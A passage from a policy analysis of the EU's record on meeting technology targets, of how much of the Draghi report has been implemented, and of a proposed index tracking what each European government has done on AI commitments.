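The EU is also on course to miss its microchip target. It wants 20% of world production by 2030, but the Commission itself forecasts a share of under 12%, as the Court of Auditors pointed out in 2025. Governments can subsidise chip factories but can't force companies to build them, and Intel cancelled its planned site in Magdeburg.

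Some targets have worked better. In 1997 the Commission began publishing what share of single-market laws each government had failed to put into national law on time. The average fell from 6.3% that year to around 1% by 2009. A government and its parliament can pass a law by themselves, and the ranking made it obvious which governments were late.

The EU's record on renewable energy suggests that legal force matters as well. In 2001 the EU set voluntary targets for renewable electricity, and it fell slightly short of its overall goal for 2010. In 2009 it gave every country a binding target for 2020, which gave governments a stronger reason to act because they now risked a court case and not just embarrassment. The EU as a whole beat its goal of 20%, and France was the only country to miss its national target. Solar and wind power also became much cheaper in those years, so the law was not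 the only cause.

On this evidence, a yearly review of European AI would probably have a small effect if its targets were outcomes like Europe's share of world compute or the number of large AI companies, which depend mostly on American spending and on investors. It might work for decisions that governments make themselves, such as how quickly to connect a data centre to the grid or whether to tax stock options only when employees sell their shares. The Lisbon failure and the success with single-market laws both suggest asking leaders for a few specific things and publishing each country's record.

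### What happened to the Draghi report?

The Draghi report has probably influenced EU technology policy more than all the open letters combined, and it contains a version of nearly everything The54 want. Draghi recommended an EU-wide company form, deeper capital markets, fewer rules for small technology firms and a €200 billion research programme. He also proposed funding whole research institutions based on their excellence, much as the European Research Council funds individual scientists, and a framework for leaders to set common competitiveness priorities.

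Even so, governments and the Commission have been slow to carry it out. In September 2025, the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, found that 43 of 383 recommendations had been fully implemented and roughly another fifth partly implemented. This matches the Tony Blair Institute's figure from autumn 2025, which was 11% of nearly 400.

The 11% figure is useful for embarrassing governments, but it measures progress only roughly. It gives a minor change in a reporting rule the same weight as Draghi's call for €750–800 billion of extra investment a year. It also covers only one year, and Parliament and the Council often need longer than that to agree a single law. It does not cover anything that has happened since, including the first Digital Omnibus, so it would be wrong to quote it as the position in December 2026.

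It is also hard to decide when a recommendation has been implemented. Suppose Parliament accepts the governments' version of EU Inc. A tracker could mark the company form as done because the EU would have one, or as not done because a founder would still need local lawyers. Governments will prefer the first answer, while The54, who asked for a "true" 28th regime, would presumably choose the second.

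Draghi had advantages that The54 lack. Von der Leyen commissioned his report, he had run the European Central Bank, and officials had his recommendations when they planned the Commission's new term. Even with that backing, only about a tenth of his recommendations had been fully implemented after a year, so the 59 signatories should not expect much from one letter. They might achieve more by choosing two or three unfinished recommendations and pressing the governments that are blocking them.

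### The planned AI index

The group intends to follow up. Its website has a section for progress, and Sankowski told Kostanic about a new AI index meant to hold politicians to account. Stanford already publishes an AI Index, so another count of models, papers and investment would add little. A record of what each European government promised and then did would be more useful, and nobody seems to publish a good one for AI.

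The index could begin with the demands in the letter. For each country, it could show whether the government supports a central register for EU Inc, when it taxes stock options, how much it has committed to a gigafactory and whether it helps pay for an institute that chooses staff on merit. These facts are easy to collect, and most are hard to dispute. Portuguese voters, for example, could see whether their government is holding up a rule that its ministers say they want.

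Spending and purchasing would be more difficult. If the index rewarded governments for buying from European AI providers, some signatories' companies would profit from a higher score, and a hospital that chose a better American product would lower its country's score. The signatories could avoid much of this problem by having independent researchers run the index and publish its data. They could also measure whether public bodies can keep their AI services running after losing a foreign supplier, instead of how much those bodies buy from European companies.

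The first edition would be most useful if it came out before leaders discuss AI again in February 2027. Even a single page showing where the 27 governments stand on EU Inc and stock options would give leaders something specific to answer for, and The54's signatory in each country could take it to the local press.
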